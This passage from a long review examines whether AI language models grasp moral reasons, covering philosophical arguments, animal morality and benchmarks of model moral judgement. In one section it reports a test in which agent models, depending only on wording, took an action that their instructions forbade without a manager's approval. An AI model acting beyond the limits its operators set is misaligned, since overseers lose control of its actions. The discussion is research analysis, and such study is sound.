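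But Brophy would accept a good explanation that the system made up afterwards, which he calls "sound confabulation". That may be enough for a bus company, which mainly needs to know that the bus will do the right thing. It isn't enough for moral competence in May's sense or the kind of agency Semler describes, which both require the reasons to have produced the act. So even if a system met all ten criteria, that wouldn't settle the dispute between Semler and Véliz.

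### Standing behind one's words

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, thinks machines can't be moral because ethics is personal in a way that science isn't. *Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) tells the story of Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue, Zack will probably live for another ten years, with a reduced quality of life. Adam asks an app that predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise. He does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

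Most readers will feel that something has gone wrong, though nobody would call Adam shallow for using an app to work out his mortgage payments or letting a good mechanic decide how to fix his car. Sparrow explains the difference by saying that a moral problem belongs to the person who faces it. Anyone can do Adam's sums for him, but if he comes to regret how his father died, he will feel remorse for his own decision.

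From this Sparrow builds an argument about machines:

1. A being makes a moral decision only if the decision is its own problem, one over which it could intelligibly feel remorse.
2. We can make sense of remorse only in a being whose life, face and body allow us to tell real remorse from a pretence.
3. Machines have no such lives, faces or bodies.
4. Therefore machines don't make moral decisions.

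Put loosely, nothing is at stake for the machine, because guilt can't ruin its life and forgiveness can't change it. Sparrow adds that a machine can't give moral advice with any authority, because it can't stand behind its words. The speaker matters because a sentence that is profound when a wise person says it can be banal when printed on a tea towel.

The story about Adam shows less about machines than it seems to, because he would have been just as shallow if he had handed the decision to a wise uncle and slept well. The app also only gives verdicts, whereas someone who consults a model today can have a conversation. Zack spent his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, but in his own life he often put his family first. A model could prompt Adam to consider whether Zack's arguments or his conduct are better evidence of what Zack would want. If Adam then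 lay awake thinking about that, consulting the model would have made him less shallow.

Sparrow's argument about authority is stronger. If a woman who once had to make this decision about her own father tells Adam that he will be able to live with either choice, he has a reason to believe her. The same words from a model should carry less weight. But Adam can assess some advice, such as the point about Zack's life, without trusting its source, just as readers of an advice column can learn from a columnist they know nothing about.

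A person can also understand a moral problem that isn't their own. Adam's friend may see more clearly than he does what he ought to do, partly because she won't have to live with the result. Sparrow could reply that the friend has faced hard decisions herself and knows what remorse is, but this doesn't show that she needed that experience to see what Adam should do. The demand for an expressive face and body is harder to defend. A man whose illness has paralysed his face can feel remorse and tell us so by typing. We believe him because we know what people are like, so the difficulty with a machine may be that we don't know what machines are like, not that it has no remorse to express.

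Enzo Fenoglio, a computer scientist at University College London, defends a different link between speaking and accountability. If your neighbour tells you the mushrooms in her garden are safe to eat, you can ask how she knows. If you fall ill, you can blame her, and you'll be slower to believe her next time. On a view that goes back to the philosopher Robert Brandom, part of asserting something is taking on a commitment that others can hold you to.

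Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that a language model never takes on such commitments. When it writes that the mushrooms are safe, people decide whether that is correct and whether to rely on it, and people bear the responsibility. He thinks this would be true however capable the model was. Even a model that withdrew its claim when challenged and explained its mistake would only be behaving like someone with a commitment. To have one, it would need a position in a practice where others could challenge and penalise it, and where it would bear the consequences. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems that position.

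He may be right about who has to answer for the mushrooms in 2026, but it is less clear what follows about understanding. If understanding depends on a position in society that no behaviour or ability can supply, then a parliament could give that position to only one of two identical machines. It would be strange if only that machine could see why Ruth let Sam down. A follower of Brandom might answer that nobody can grasp a reason without having taken part in giving and asking for reasons. But models do seem to take some part in this, since people challenge them and they defend or correct what they wrote. They have nothing to lose, but that seems more like a reason not to rely on their word than a reason to think they can't follow an argument.

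### Rats, monkeys and a chimpanzee called Duane

Philosophers who write about animals have also had to separate abilities that people usually have together, including caring about others. Fitzpatrick describes an experiment in which rats opened a door to let a distressed companion out of a compartment full of water. When they could choose between freeing the companion and reaching food, they tended to free the companion first. Rats that had been in the water themselves learned to open the door faster, as Hume or Véliz might have predicted.

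Some animals also seem to follow norms, such as not playing too roughly with a weaker partner. Capuchin monkeys that received cucumber while a partner got a grape became less willing to take part, and some threw the cucumber at the experimenter. They may have been objecting to the inequality or just have expected better from the experimenter. Researchers who study AI models have the same difficulty, because the models' behaviour also fits more than one explanation.

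Grasping moral reasons is different from having empathy. The primatologist Frans de Waal believed that chimpanzees have empathy and a basic sense of fairness, but he was reluctant to call them moral beings because there is little evidence that they judge acts that don't affect them. Language models, by contrast, will produce long judgments of anyone's conduct, but it is doubtful whether they care about any of it.

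The philosopher Mark Rowlands thinks caring can be enough for acting on a moral reason. If a rat is reliably distressed by a companion's distress, and this moves the rat to help, then the companion's distress is the rat's reason for helping, even if the rat can't reflect on this. Rowlands calls such an animal a moral subject but doesn't think it is morally responsible. In IAI's *Animal Morality*, he dismisses the medieval practice of putting animals on trial as silly.

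Not everyone separates moral motives from blame so sharply. Fitzpatrick describes Duane, a chimpanzee who wanted a female called Lola to leave the group with him. When she didn't follow, he beat her and threw her from a tree, and she died. On Rowlands's view, we can say that Duane had a bad motive but isn't to blame. Others hold that blame is a response to ill will or indifference towards others, which Duane clearly showed. Behdadi argues in *A Practice-Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency* that moral agency is a matter of taking part in a practice of holding one another responsible, and finds support for this in how dogs and their relatives play. A dog that bites too hard may lose its playmate, which matters to the dog. People scold AI models too, and the models reply with apologies, but it isn't clear that a scolding matters to a model.

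Saying that the rat isn't moral because it can't reflect and that the model isn't moral because it can't feel amounts to requiring both reflection and feeling. People have both, but that doesn't show that morality needs both. Hume came close to giving an argument for requiring both, since he thought that our feelings become moral only once we correct them by taking a wider view. This explains why the rat's sympathy might not be enough, but not why a being that already took the wider view would also need sympathy.

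## How well models find and weigh moral considerations

Researchers can test parts of a model's moral reasoning without settling what it feels. They can check whether it notices what matters in a case and weighs those things sensibly when it reaches a verdict. Many studies have taken a simpler approach and asked people whose answers they prefer.

### What people's preferences show

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell its written answers from a person's. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to moral questions, using GPT-4, a model from 2023. In the study, 299 American adults read ten pairs of answers about whether and why an act was wrong, with one answer in each pair written by GPT-4 and the other by a university student. Without being told who had written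 what, participants rated GPT-4's answers as more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent. But they could also tell which answers were the machine's, so GPT-4 failed the test. According to the magazine The Psychologist, the researchers suspected that it failed because its answers seemed too good, though their length and wording may also have given them away.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model with the Ethicist column in the *New York Times*, a stronger rival than students answering questions for a study. It found that the model could match the column in how much moral expertise people saw in the advice.

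In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed people justifications for choices in various dilemmas, such as whether to push someone in front of a runaway trolley to save others. Participants guessed whether a person or a model had written each justification, and also said whether they agreed with it. Their guesses were better than chance but right less than 75% of the time. They had no overall preference for human answers, and in the hardest moral dilemmas they preferred the models' answers. But they were less likely to agree with an answer if they believed an AI had written it, whether or not it had. The models were two versions of GPT-3.5 from 2022, so the detection rate is weak evidence about current models.

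The clues that influenced participants included length, typos, the word "I", and words such as "lives" and "save". A typo is good evidence that a person wrote something, but it has no bearing on whether the advice is sound. A model could therefore pass or fail a moral Turing test depending on whether it imitates people's spelling mistakes.

People's preference for a model's moral answers is also weak evidence that the model understands the question. Suppose someone asks whether Ruth did wrong by going to the coast after Sam had rung to say he didn't need a lift. One answer reads, "No, he told her not to bother." Another consists of four courteous paragraphs about trust and reliability that never mention the phone call, which settles the matter. Many people might still prefer the longer answer. A published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority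 of LLMs* (2025), attributes their result to style.

Models also have an unusual advantage in such comparisons, since developers train them to produce answers that people prefer. The preference still has some value, since most people would notice if an answer about Ruth recommended calling the police. But it can't show whether an adviser sees what matters or is just good at sounding as if they do.

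In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than models, but that models persuaded them just as much in everyday dilemmas.

### Finding what matters in a cluttered story

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and colleagues gave 12 short cases from earlier studies to six models and a group of ordinary people. For each case, respondents listed the morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, explained why each mattered, reached an overall judgement, and identified any further information they would want. Another 590 people then compared the responses two at a time, judging the parts separately instead of each answer as a whole.

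The researchers turned these comparisons into a score $\beta$ for each model, with the human responses fixed at 0. The probability that people prefer the model's response to the human one is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta}}.$$

GPT-4o scored highest at finding relevant features, with 0.33, which means people would prefer its list about 58% of the time. Four of the six models did significantly better than the humans at this task, and none did significantly worse at any of the five tasks. The comparison somewhat favored the humans, because the researchers picked the best human response to each case but used each model's first attempt.

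However, the writers of these cases have already picked out much of what matters for the reader. Kilov and colleagues point out that whoever writes such a case leaves out details like the weather and the furniture, uses words like "steal" and "lie", and ends with a question about what to do. Readers also assume that anything the writer mentions is there for a reason, as o1-mini may have done with Oliver's five small kiwis. A tidy case might state that a man is pressuring his confused aunt to give him money. In an untidy version, he admires her new television, drives her to the bank, waits while she withdraws £300 "like last week", and buys them both fish and chips on the way home. The reader then has to work out that the withdrawal matters more than the meal.

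In a second experiment, the researchers took 12 stories from an unpublished collection and had GPT-4o remove morally loaded words and add irrelevant detail. This time, three of the six models did significantly worse than ordinary people at finding the relevant features, and two did worse at weighing them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest at finding features, at −0.35, which means people would prefer its list about 41% of the time. The models did about as well as people at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion.

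The irrelevant detail may not have caused the difference. The stories were new, not the original 12 with details added, so they may have been harder in other ways. The original cases may also have been in the models' training data. To isolate the effect of irrelevant detail, researchers would have to test the same model on the same case with and without that detail.

The second experiment also included professional philosophers, who did no better than ordinary people at any of the five tasks. Perhaps training in ethics doesn't help with everyday cases, or perhaps it does and the people comparing the responses couldn't tell, which would make their verdicts on the models doubtful too. Lazar, who worked on the study, has become sceptical of such ratings because length and style affect them. He also writes that models beat humans, including philosophers, at finding the relevant features of written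 cases. This experiment doesn't support that claim, because no model was significantly better at it than the ordinary people or the philosophers.

### The same case with and without distractions

In July 2026, Kilov and colleagues published MORPH-1K, a test that does compare each case with a version that includes distractions. GPT-5.4 wrote its 1,000 cases, which cover all five moral foundations in settings from family life to the treatment of outsiders. To distract the models, the researchers added irrelevant details to the case itself, or preceded the case with either a short, unrelated story (sometimes an upsetting or cheerful one) or someone else's unrelated chat with an AI. Two experts checked a sample of the added details and almost always agreed that they were irrelevant.

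Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each version. The researchers didn't want an AI model to judge the lists, because they would first have to know that the judge could recognise moral relevance, which is the very ability in question. They compare this to having students mark each other's homework. Instead, they used a separate model to turn each feature into a vector and measured how closely the vectors matched. If $A$ is the list from one version and $B$ the list from the other, the similarity is

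$$S(A, B) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \max_{b \in B} \cos(a, b).$$

The researchers find the closest match in $B$ for each feature in $A$, then average the results. They also do this from $B$ to $A$.

The models' average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for two unrelated cases had a similarity of 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the features were about. A much weaker model, with half a billion parameters, sometimes scored as low as unrelated cases, so the measure can detect failure.

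The average could still hide a serious mistake. Suppose a model lists eight features of the aunt's story, each with a match of 0.86 in the other list. If a distraction makes the model overlook one, and the closest match for that feature drops to 0.61, the average falls only to 0.83. That would still look like a good result, even if the missing feature was the £300.

Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that stability isn't enough, since a model that listed the same vague features every time would be perfectly stable. But that model's lists would be as similar for unrelated cases as for the same case, and the tested models' lists were not. The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because the researchers scored them with a dictionary of moral words and favoured those that expressed the intended moral concern most clearly. The 2025 experiment, by contrast, had removed loaded words. MORPH-1K therefore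 provides good evidence that distractions don't stop current models from finding moral features that the text makes fairly plain. It provides less evidence about whether they would recognise a trip to the bank as pressure when nobody has described it that way.

Pictures and video would be a harder test, because they show morally irrelevant details along with the relevant ones. Zhu and Lazar mention EgoNormia, a test in which models did far worse than people at judging what would be appropriate in scenes filmed from a first-person viewpoint. Lazar thinks many of its multiple-choice questions are ambiguous. His group has labelled 190 video clips for a test without fixed options, but the group has no human results for comparison, and he draws no firm conclusion about how well models do.

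### Scoring answers against philosophers' criteria

*MoReBench* relies on experts to decide in advance what a good answer should contain. Chiu and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, most of them with doctorates. For each of 1,000 cases, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria and another reviewed them, for a total of 23,018. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something very harmful to the answer, to +3, for something essential. An answer scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it meets every negative criterion and no positive one. An AI judge, GPT-oss-120b, decides which criteria an answer meets. Its decisions agree fairly well with those of human experts, but far from perfectly.

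The best models' answers score about 60% to 75%. Chiu and colleagues focus on the reasoning that models write before answering. On average, this reasoning met 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those for logical reasoning, which concern how an answer connects and balances different considerations. In one case, about an AI chess tutor, coaches worried that pupils who relied on it would stop thinking for themselves. GPT-5-mini recognized that this could also harm the pupils' results in an upcoming tournament, but Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't. An adviser should make that connection, though it depends more on knowledge of chess than of morality.

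The written reasoning may also be a poor guide to what a model can do. For commercial models, the researchers usually had only a summary of the reasoning. In every category except avoiding harm, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning met about a third of the criteria or fewer. Yet when Zhu and Lazar scored the final answers of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro got the highest score, 75.1.

A score of 70% also doesn't necessarily mean that an answer was mediocre. To check that the criteria didn't favour one side of a dilemma, Chiu and colleagues had two groups of experts write high-quality analyses of 30 cases, arguing for opposite conclusions. The two groups averaged 53% and 55% of a perfect score. Their analyses were only about 500 words long, which left less room to cover everything, but the scores suggest that a thoughtful answer can miss much of what another philosopher would have included.

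Chiu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between models' scores on this test and their scores in mathematics or programming. This could mean that skill in those subjects doesn't carry over to moral problems. But if scores on the moral test depend on how much of its reasoning a model displays, they may not measure moral skill well enough to show that.

### Letting models write the criteria

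Zhu and Lazar argue that *MoReBench* underestimates models because it gave them a different task from the one it gave philosophers. The philosophers listed what any good analysis should consider, while the models had to write one analysis. Writing a good analysis involves selecting what seems most important, so an omission doesn't show that the model couldn't have thought of the missing consideration.

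In June 2026, Zhu and Lazar therefore had models do the philosophers' task and write criteria for 100 of the cases. The same AI judge checked whether each model's list included the moral point in each philosopher's criterion. The table compares these results with the scores for the models' written analyses, for three leading models and four small ones.

| Model | Score for its written analysis | Philosophers' points that its criteria captured (%) |
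|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

If these figures are right, the leading models can identify most of what the philosophers thought worth considering, and they omitted some of it only because they were asked to write an analysis. That would undermine the pessimistic reading of *MoReBench*.

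However, Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, captured more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro and nearly as many as GPT-5.4. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge to identify most of what matters. They may be right, since pretraining exposes models to a lot of moral discussion. But the task may also be too easy, because a list that includes "considers the effects on everyone involved" and "respects people's autonomy" might get credit for many specific points in almost any case.

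One could check this by comparing a model's list for one case with the philosophers' criteria for an unrelated case, much as MORPH-1K does with its lists of features. If a list about a chess tutor covered 75% of the criteria for a case about rationing medicine, covering 89% of the criteria for the right case would be much less impressive.

The table also shows a difference between the models that doesn't appear in their lists. The three leading models scored 68 to 72 for their written analyses and the four small ones 53 to 58, so the small models were much worse at using the considerations they could list. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 3.5 9B, a newer small model, scored 72.4 for its analyses on the full set of 500 public cases. Zhu and Lazar suggest that post-training may account for some of the difference.

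### Whether the philosophers missed things

The models' lists also contained points that the philosophers' lists didn't. Zhu and Lazar looked for these in 100 cases where the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own. Adding up the comparisons for 11 models, they counted 5,748 points that only the model had made and 2,542 that only the philosopher had made, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. They counted a point only if a measure of text similarity and GPT-5.4 both classified it as unique to one side.

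Some of the models' extra points are substantial. The models mentioned deception or manipulation 185 times where the philosophers hadn't, and the philosophers mentioned it 23 times where the models hadn't. For humiliation or shame, the counts were 47 and 4. But about four-fifths of the models' surplus comes from two categories, "practical wisdom or framing" and "epistemic humility". These include advice to present the dilemma in a balanced way, distinguish facts from assumptions, and connect the reasoning to the conclusion. This is good advice for writing about any problem, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some people won't count it as moral consideration. On consequences, harms and benefits, the two sides were about even, with 878 extra points from the models and 917 from the philosophers.

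Zhu and Lazar then asked why the models' analyses had scored so much lower than their lists. They found 5,181 pairs in which a philosopher and a model had written criteria that made much the same point. The analyses met the philosopher's version 81.4% of the time and the model's version 89.4%. Philosophers often combined two requirements in one criterion, such as whether an arrangement was "suitable and humane", or added a requirement about how the answer should express the point.

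This broke the benchmark's rules, which required each criterion to test one thing and to suit most good answers, not just one line of argument. GPT-5.4 classified 44% of the philosophers' criteria as too specific and drafted new versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. Scoring the same answers against the revised criteria raised the average from 70.9 to 89.3, and each model's score rose by between 16.8 and 20.8 points.

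Zhu and Lazar are right that a badly written criterion can penalise a good answer, but making criteria vaguer raises scores whether or not the originals were unfair. Suppose a philosopher's criterion for the aunt's story requires the answer to mention that she withdrew the same amount last week. If the revised version requires only that the answer consider her interests, many more answers will meet it, including some that overlooked the earlier withdrawal. On the revised positive criteria, Gemma 3 4B, which has only four billion parameters, did slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4. Either the two models are about equally good at the moral analysis of written cases, or the revised criteria no longer separate good answers from adequate ones.

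AI models also did most of the judging. They decided which points the lists shared, which criteria were too specific, how to rewrite them, and whether the answers met them. Zhu and Lazar compared three judges and chose GPT-5.4 to find the overly specific criteria because it was the strictest. All three ranked the philosophers' criteria last, but judges that learned to write in similar ways could share a preference for criteria that read like their own. The MORPH-1K paper, which Lazar also co-wrote, warns about students marking each other's homework, and that applies here too. Human philosophers could check a sample of the decisions without knowing who wrote which criteria.

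### Listing considerations is not weighing them

Suppose the woman who promised her father that she would never put him in a care home asks two advisers what to do. Both list her promise, his safety, her exhaustion and his fear of care homes. The first advises her to look for a home because he could be killed on the road. The second advises her to keep him with her because she promised, and suggests buying him a brighter coat so that drivers can see him more easily. The lists are equally complete, but the second adviser gives his safety far too little weight.

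*MoReBench* can't easily catch that mistake. Its criteria can require an answer to discuss how a promise bears on safety, but they are meant to be fair to both sides of a dilemma, so they mostly leave open how much weight the promise and safety should each get. That is sensible where reasonable people disagree, but it means an answer can score well by appearing to weigh the considerations, even if its conclusion depends on something else.

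Zhu and Lazar believe the scores on the revised criteria show that even small models can weigh considerations. They are more cautious about whether the models' recommendations then fit that weighing, which they say can't be judged without testing whether the argument holds together. The same caution seems to apply to the weighing itself. Their results show most clearly that models can name the considerations and discuss them in an organised way.

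The 2025 experiment by Kilov and colleagues tested weighing more directly by having models divide 100 points among the features they had found. GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than people on the tidy cases, but none of the six models did better than people on the cluttered ones. These results depend on the raters' judgments of the right weights, and nobody knows the correct ones. Another test is whether a model weighs things the same way when someone only rewords the question, which doesn't require agreement about what the weights should be.

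### Reconstructing a moral argument

Kierans and colleagues tested whether models can reason from moral premises to a conclusion. They used a model to extract arguments from Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles on three ethical theories, and a human expert then checked the arguments. In some questions, the model being tested saw an argument's premises and had to supply the conclusion, and in others it saw the conclusion and had to supply the premises. It usually also saw the relevant passage from the article.

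According to one argument, false belief is bad in itself, deceiving people and breaking promises to them both tend to cause it, and acts that cause something bad in itself are wrong unless something overrides this. The conclusion is that deception and promise-breaking are wrong even when they cause no pain. Someone would need this kind of reasoning to explain why Ruth let Sam down in the version where his sister took him to hospital after all.

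The researchers scored answers by precision $P$, the share of a model's claims that were correct, and recall $R$, the share of the correct claims that it found. They combined the two as

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, but these low scores partly reflect the scoring method. A model that finds the one correct conclusion and adds three others that the premises might also support has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25, so it scores only 0.4. The models had been instructed to give every conclusion that the premises supported, so they lost marks partly for following instructions. They also sometimes got no credit for splitting a conclusion into two claims, such as one about deception and another about promises.

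When Kierans and colleagues told five newer models how many premises to look for, their scores on those questions rose sharply, with Claude Opus 4.5 going from 0.51 to 0.66. With one improved set of instructions for all the questions, the five models' average rose from 0.51 to 0.58. Choosing the best instructions for each model after seeing the results brought all five to between 0.65 and 0.68, but this overstates their ability, because some of those results will have been lucky. Nobody knows what a philosopher would score, and the AI judge's verdicts matched those of the human who checked it only moderately well.

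So the low scores aren't good evidence that models can't follow moral arguments, and higher scores wouldn't have been strong evidence that they can. When the researchers removed the passage and left only the premises, most models did about as well as before, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably better. Models that can infer what follows from the premises might produce this result, but so might models that have memorised the arguments. These are famous arguments from an encyclopedia that was very probably in the training data, and Kierans and colleagues think the models relied on prior knowledge. A student who has learned the standard objections to hedonism can supply the missing line of any of them, but may still not know what to say when a neighbour asks whether a choice she made was right.

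## Whether a model's moral judgements fit together

That student might also tell the neighbour on Monday that her choice was fine and on Friday that it wasn't. Researchers can learn little from one good answer about how the model produced it, so they also compare the model's answers with one another.

Lazar separates three properties to look for in a model's moral judgements. Consistency means giving the same answer to the same question. If someone asks a model in two separate conversations whether Ruth wronged Sam by going to the coast, it should reach the same verdict both times. Robustness means giving the same answer when only something morally irrelevant changes, such as Ruth's name or the colour of her car. Coherence means giving verdicts that make sense together when cases differ in morally relevant ways. A model that condemned Ruth for leaving Sam without a lift to the barber, but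 excused her for leaving him without a lift to the hospital, would be incoherent unless it could point to some other difference.

A system that weighs reasons should show all three. If its verdict on Ruth depends on her promise and on Sam's need, the verdict shouldn't change while both stay the same, and a more urgent need should only count further against her. But even a careful judge may go either way when the reasons are finely balanced, so if a system changes its verdict on a hard dilemma, that is weaker evidence that it isn't weighing reasons than if it changes its verdict on an easy one. Lazar also doesn't want models to stick to their past verdicts no matter what. Following the philosopher John Rawls, he thinks of coherence as adjusting judgements to fit one another, so a conflict between two judgements is a reason to rethink at least one.

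Some older models didn't even answer the same question consistently, and a model could be consistent on one dilemma but not on another. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports the results of asking two models 1,000 times whether to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7%, and otherwise mostly avoided a clear answer. o1-mini, an early reasoning model, answered yes 99.2% of the time. When asked whether to push a man off a footbridge, GPT-4o never answered yes, while o1-mini answered yes 40.1% of the time and no 19.4%, and often refused to answer.

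### Changes that shouldn't matter

Very small changes to how a question is presented can affect a model's verdict. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to do so. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences were unreliable.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In a second study, with 490 people, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. A model with this bias might answer "no" when a nurse asks whether she should report a colleague, and "no" again when she asks whether she should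 keep quiet.

The preference for inaction isn't clearly a mistake, because many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, but no similar argument supports the preference for answering "no".

Irrelevant things affect people too. In some experiments, the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so, though critics question these results. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in models. They put a short, unrelated story before each moral question that was pleasant (a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell).

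On questions with an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose the right action by an average of 30 percentage points. Most of that drop came from adding any story at all, since unpleasant stories lowered the probability by at most nine points compared with neutral ones. Emotion mattered more when models judged other people's conduct. Unpleasant stories raised Gemma-3-4B's probability of answering "It's wrong" by 48 points compared with no story, and by 53 points compared with a neutral one.

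Neither telling the models to ignore irrelevant context nor letting Qwen3-4B reason before answering reliably helped. After a story about an untidy roommate, Qwen3-4B wrote that the user might be in a bad mood, which could influence their decision. It seems to have been predicting what the user would do instead of working out what they should do.

Three of the four main models that Shaw and colleagues tested have only three or four billion parameters, and the effects on the fourth, GPT-4.1, were smaller. Similarly, *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* reports that, in tests of seven models, adding emotions to a description reversed up to 20% of verdicts, but more capable models were less susceptible. Consistent with this, Kilov and colleagues found that leading models still pick out much the same moral features despite distractions.

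But rewording can still have a large effect on recent models. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* tested nine of them as agents that had to decide whether to act. In one scenario, the agent detects a chemical leak and an engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario with the same facts and figures, and ran each one 100 times. In its largest gap, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always took the action with one wording and almost never with another, a difference of 99 percentage points. GPT-5.4's largest gap was 97 points, and eight of the nine models had at least one gap of more than 50 points. These figures are the largest of 15 comparisons for each model, so the typical gap was smaller.

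On average, the same models responded sensibly to facts that did matter. In another scenario, the agent could recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who had already turned one down because of the cost. Claude recommended it 96% of the time when the fee was trivial, but only 2% of the time when the fee was half the customer's monthly pension. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario, behaviour either changed fairly steadily in one direction as the stakes rose or hardly changed.

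The researchers consider two explanations. A model may have a settled policy that differences in wording partly obscure, or it may only react to particular wordings. The orderly averages seem to fit a settled policy better. But they are of little help to a customer, who sees one answer to one wording rather than the average.

### Changes that should matter

A model that gave the same verdict on everything would be perfectly robust, so researchers also need to test changes that should alter the verdict. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of 30 one-sentence scenarios to give it a very different meaning. They had 374 Americans and four models rate how ethical the acts were, from −4 to 4.

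Rewording 30 scenarios shifted people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. People gave an average rating of −2.94 to cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" and 0.48 to cutting it off "to shave him", while GPT-4o-mini gave −3.90 and −3.82. When a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became a campaign to release rightfully convicted ones, people's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 3.86 to 3.81.

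The instructions warned that surprising words weren't errors, so GPT-4o-mini probably didn't give these ratings because it took "shave" for a typing error. It seems instead to have reacted to familiar words, like the boy who subtracts whenever he sees the word "left". Two of the other models in the study shifted their ratings by more than a point. All the models tested were from 2024 or earlier, or built on one that was. A leading model of late 2026 would very probably notice the difference between the two campaigns, especially if it reasoned first.

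A model may also respond to one relevant fact and neglect the rest. Hadi Hosseini and colleagues at Penn State had models decide which of two patients should get a kidney, given facts such as age, health, drinking habits and number of dependants. Fetzer (2026) reports in *Who gets the kidney?* that the models tended to base their choice on a single factor, such as drinking, while people balanced several. The models also almost never chose to flip a coin, whereas people often expressed indecision.

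Neither finding shows that the models are incoherent. A model that always gave the kidney to the lighter drinker would be easy to predict and its choices would fit together, but it would ignore the other patient's three children. People's use of the coin isn't obviously wiser, since Hosseini suggests that they may want to avoid responsibility for the choice.

### Ranking wrongs

Suppose a model judges that whipping a pony is worse than faking a foul in a soccer match, and that faking a foul is worse than a coach celebrating with the team that has just beaten his own. But it also judges that the coach's celebration is worse than whipping the pony. The model might explain each judgement well, but no ranking of the three acts fits all of them. These judgements are not transitive, because transitivity requires that whenever $x$ is judged worse than $y$ and $y$ worse than $z$, $x$ is also judged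 worse than $z$.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether five models' moral judgements are transitive. It used six blocks of wrongs, from severe to mild. Each block had one act for each of seven moral concerns: physical harm, hurt feelings, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. For each of the 21 pairs of acts in a block, the model had to answer "1" or "2" to pick the worse act. The researchers then swapped the two acts and asked again. Five models, six blocks and two orders gave 60 sets of 21 judgements.

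They didn't have to ask each question many times, because they could read off the probability that the model gave to each answer. Let $P_{xy}$ be the probability that it picks $x$ as worse than $y$. The easiest test is a majority condition. It asks whether there is a single ranking in which the higher act of every pair gets at least half the probability. For three acts in the order $x$, $y$, $z$, this requires

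$$P_{xy} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad P_{yz} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad P_{xz} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A stricter test replaces ½ with 0.9, so that the model has to apply its ranking firmly.

A model might instead have several rankings and draw on a different one each time, much as a person might care more about loyalty on some days than on others. This would be no bad thing in a model that serves people with different values. It also leaves a trace in the probabilities. The chance that the model draws a ranking with $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$ is at least $P_{xy} + P_{yz} - 1$. Every such ranking also has $x$ above $z$, so $P_{xz}$ can't be smaller than that. In other words,

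$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \le 1.$$

Suppose the three probabilities are $P_{xy} = 0.9$, $P_{yz} = 0.9$ and $P_{xz} = 0.6$. All of them are above one half, so the majority condition holds. But 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 is 1.2, which is more than 1, so no mixture of rankings could produce these probabilities. The first two would require at least 80% of the rankings to put $x$ above $z$, but the model picks $x$ over $z$ only 60% of the time.

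Conversely, with 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the majorities form a cycle, but a mixture of rankings could still explain them because the sum is only 0.8. With seven acts, this inequality is necessary but no longer sufficient, so the researchers used a computer to check whether any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings would fit.

The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets passed each test.

| Model | One ranking, at least 50% | One ranking, at least 90% | Mixture of rankings |
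|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
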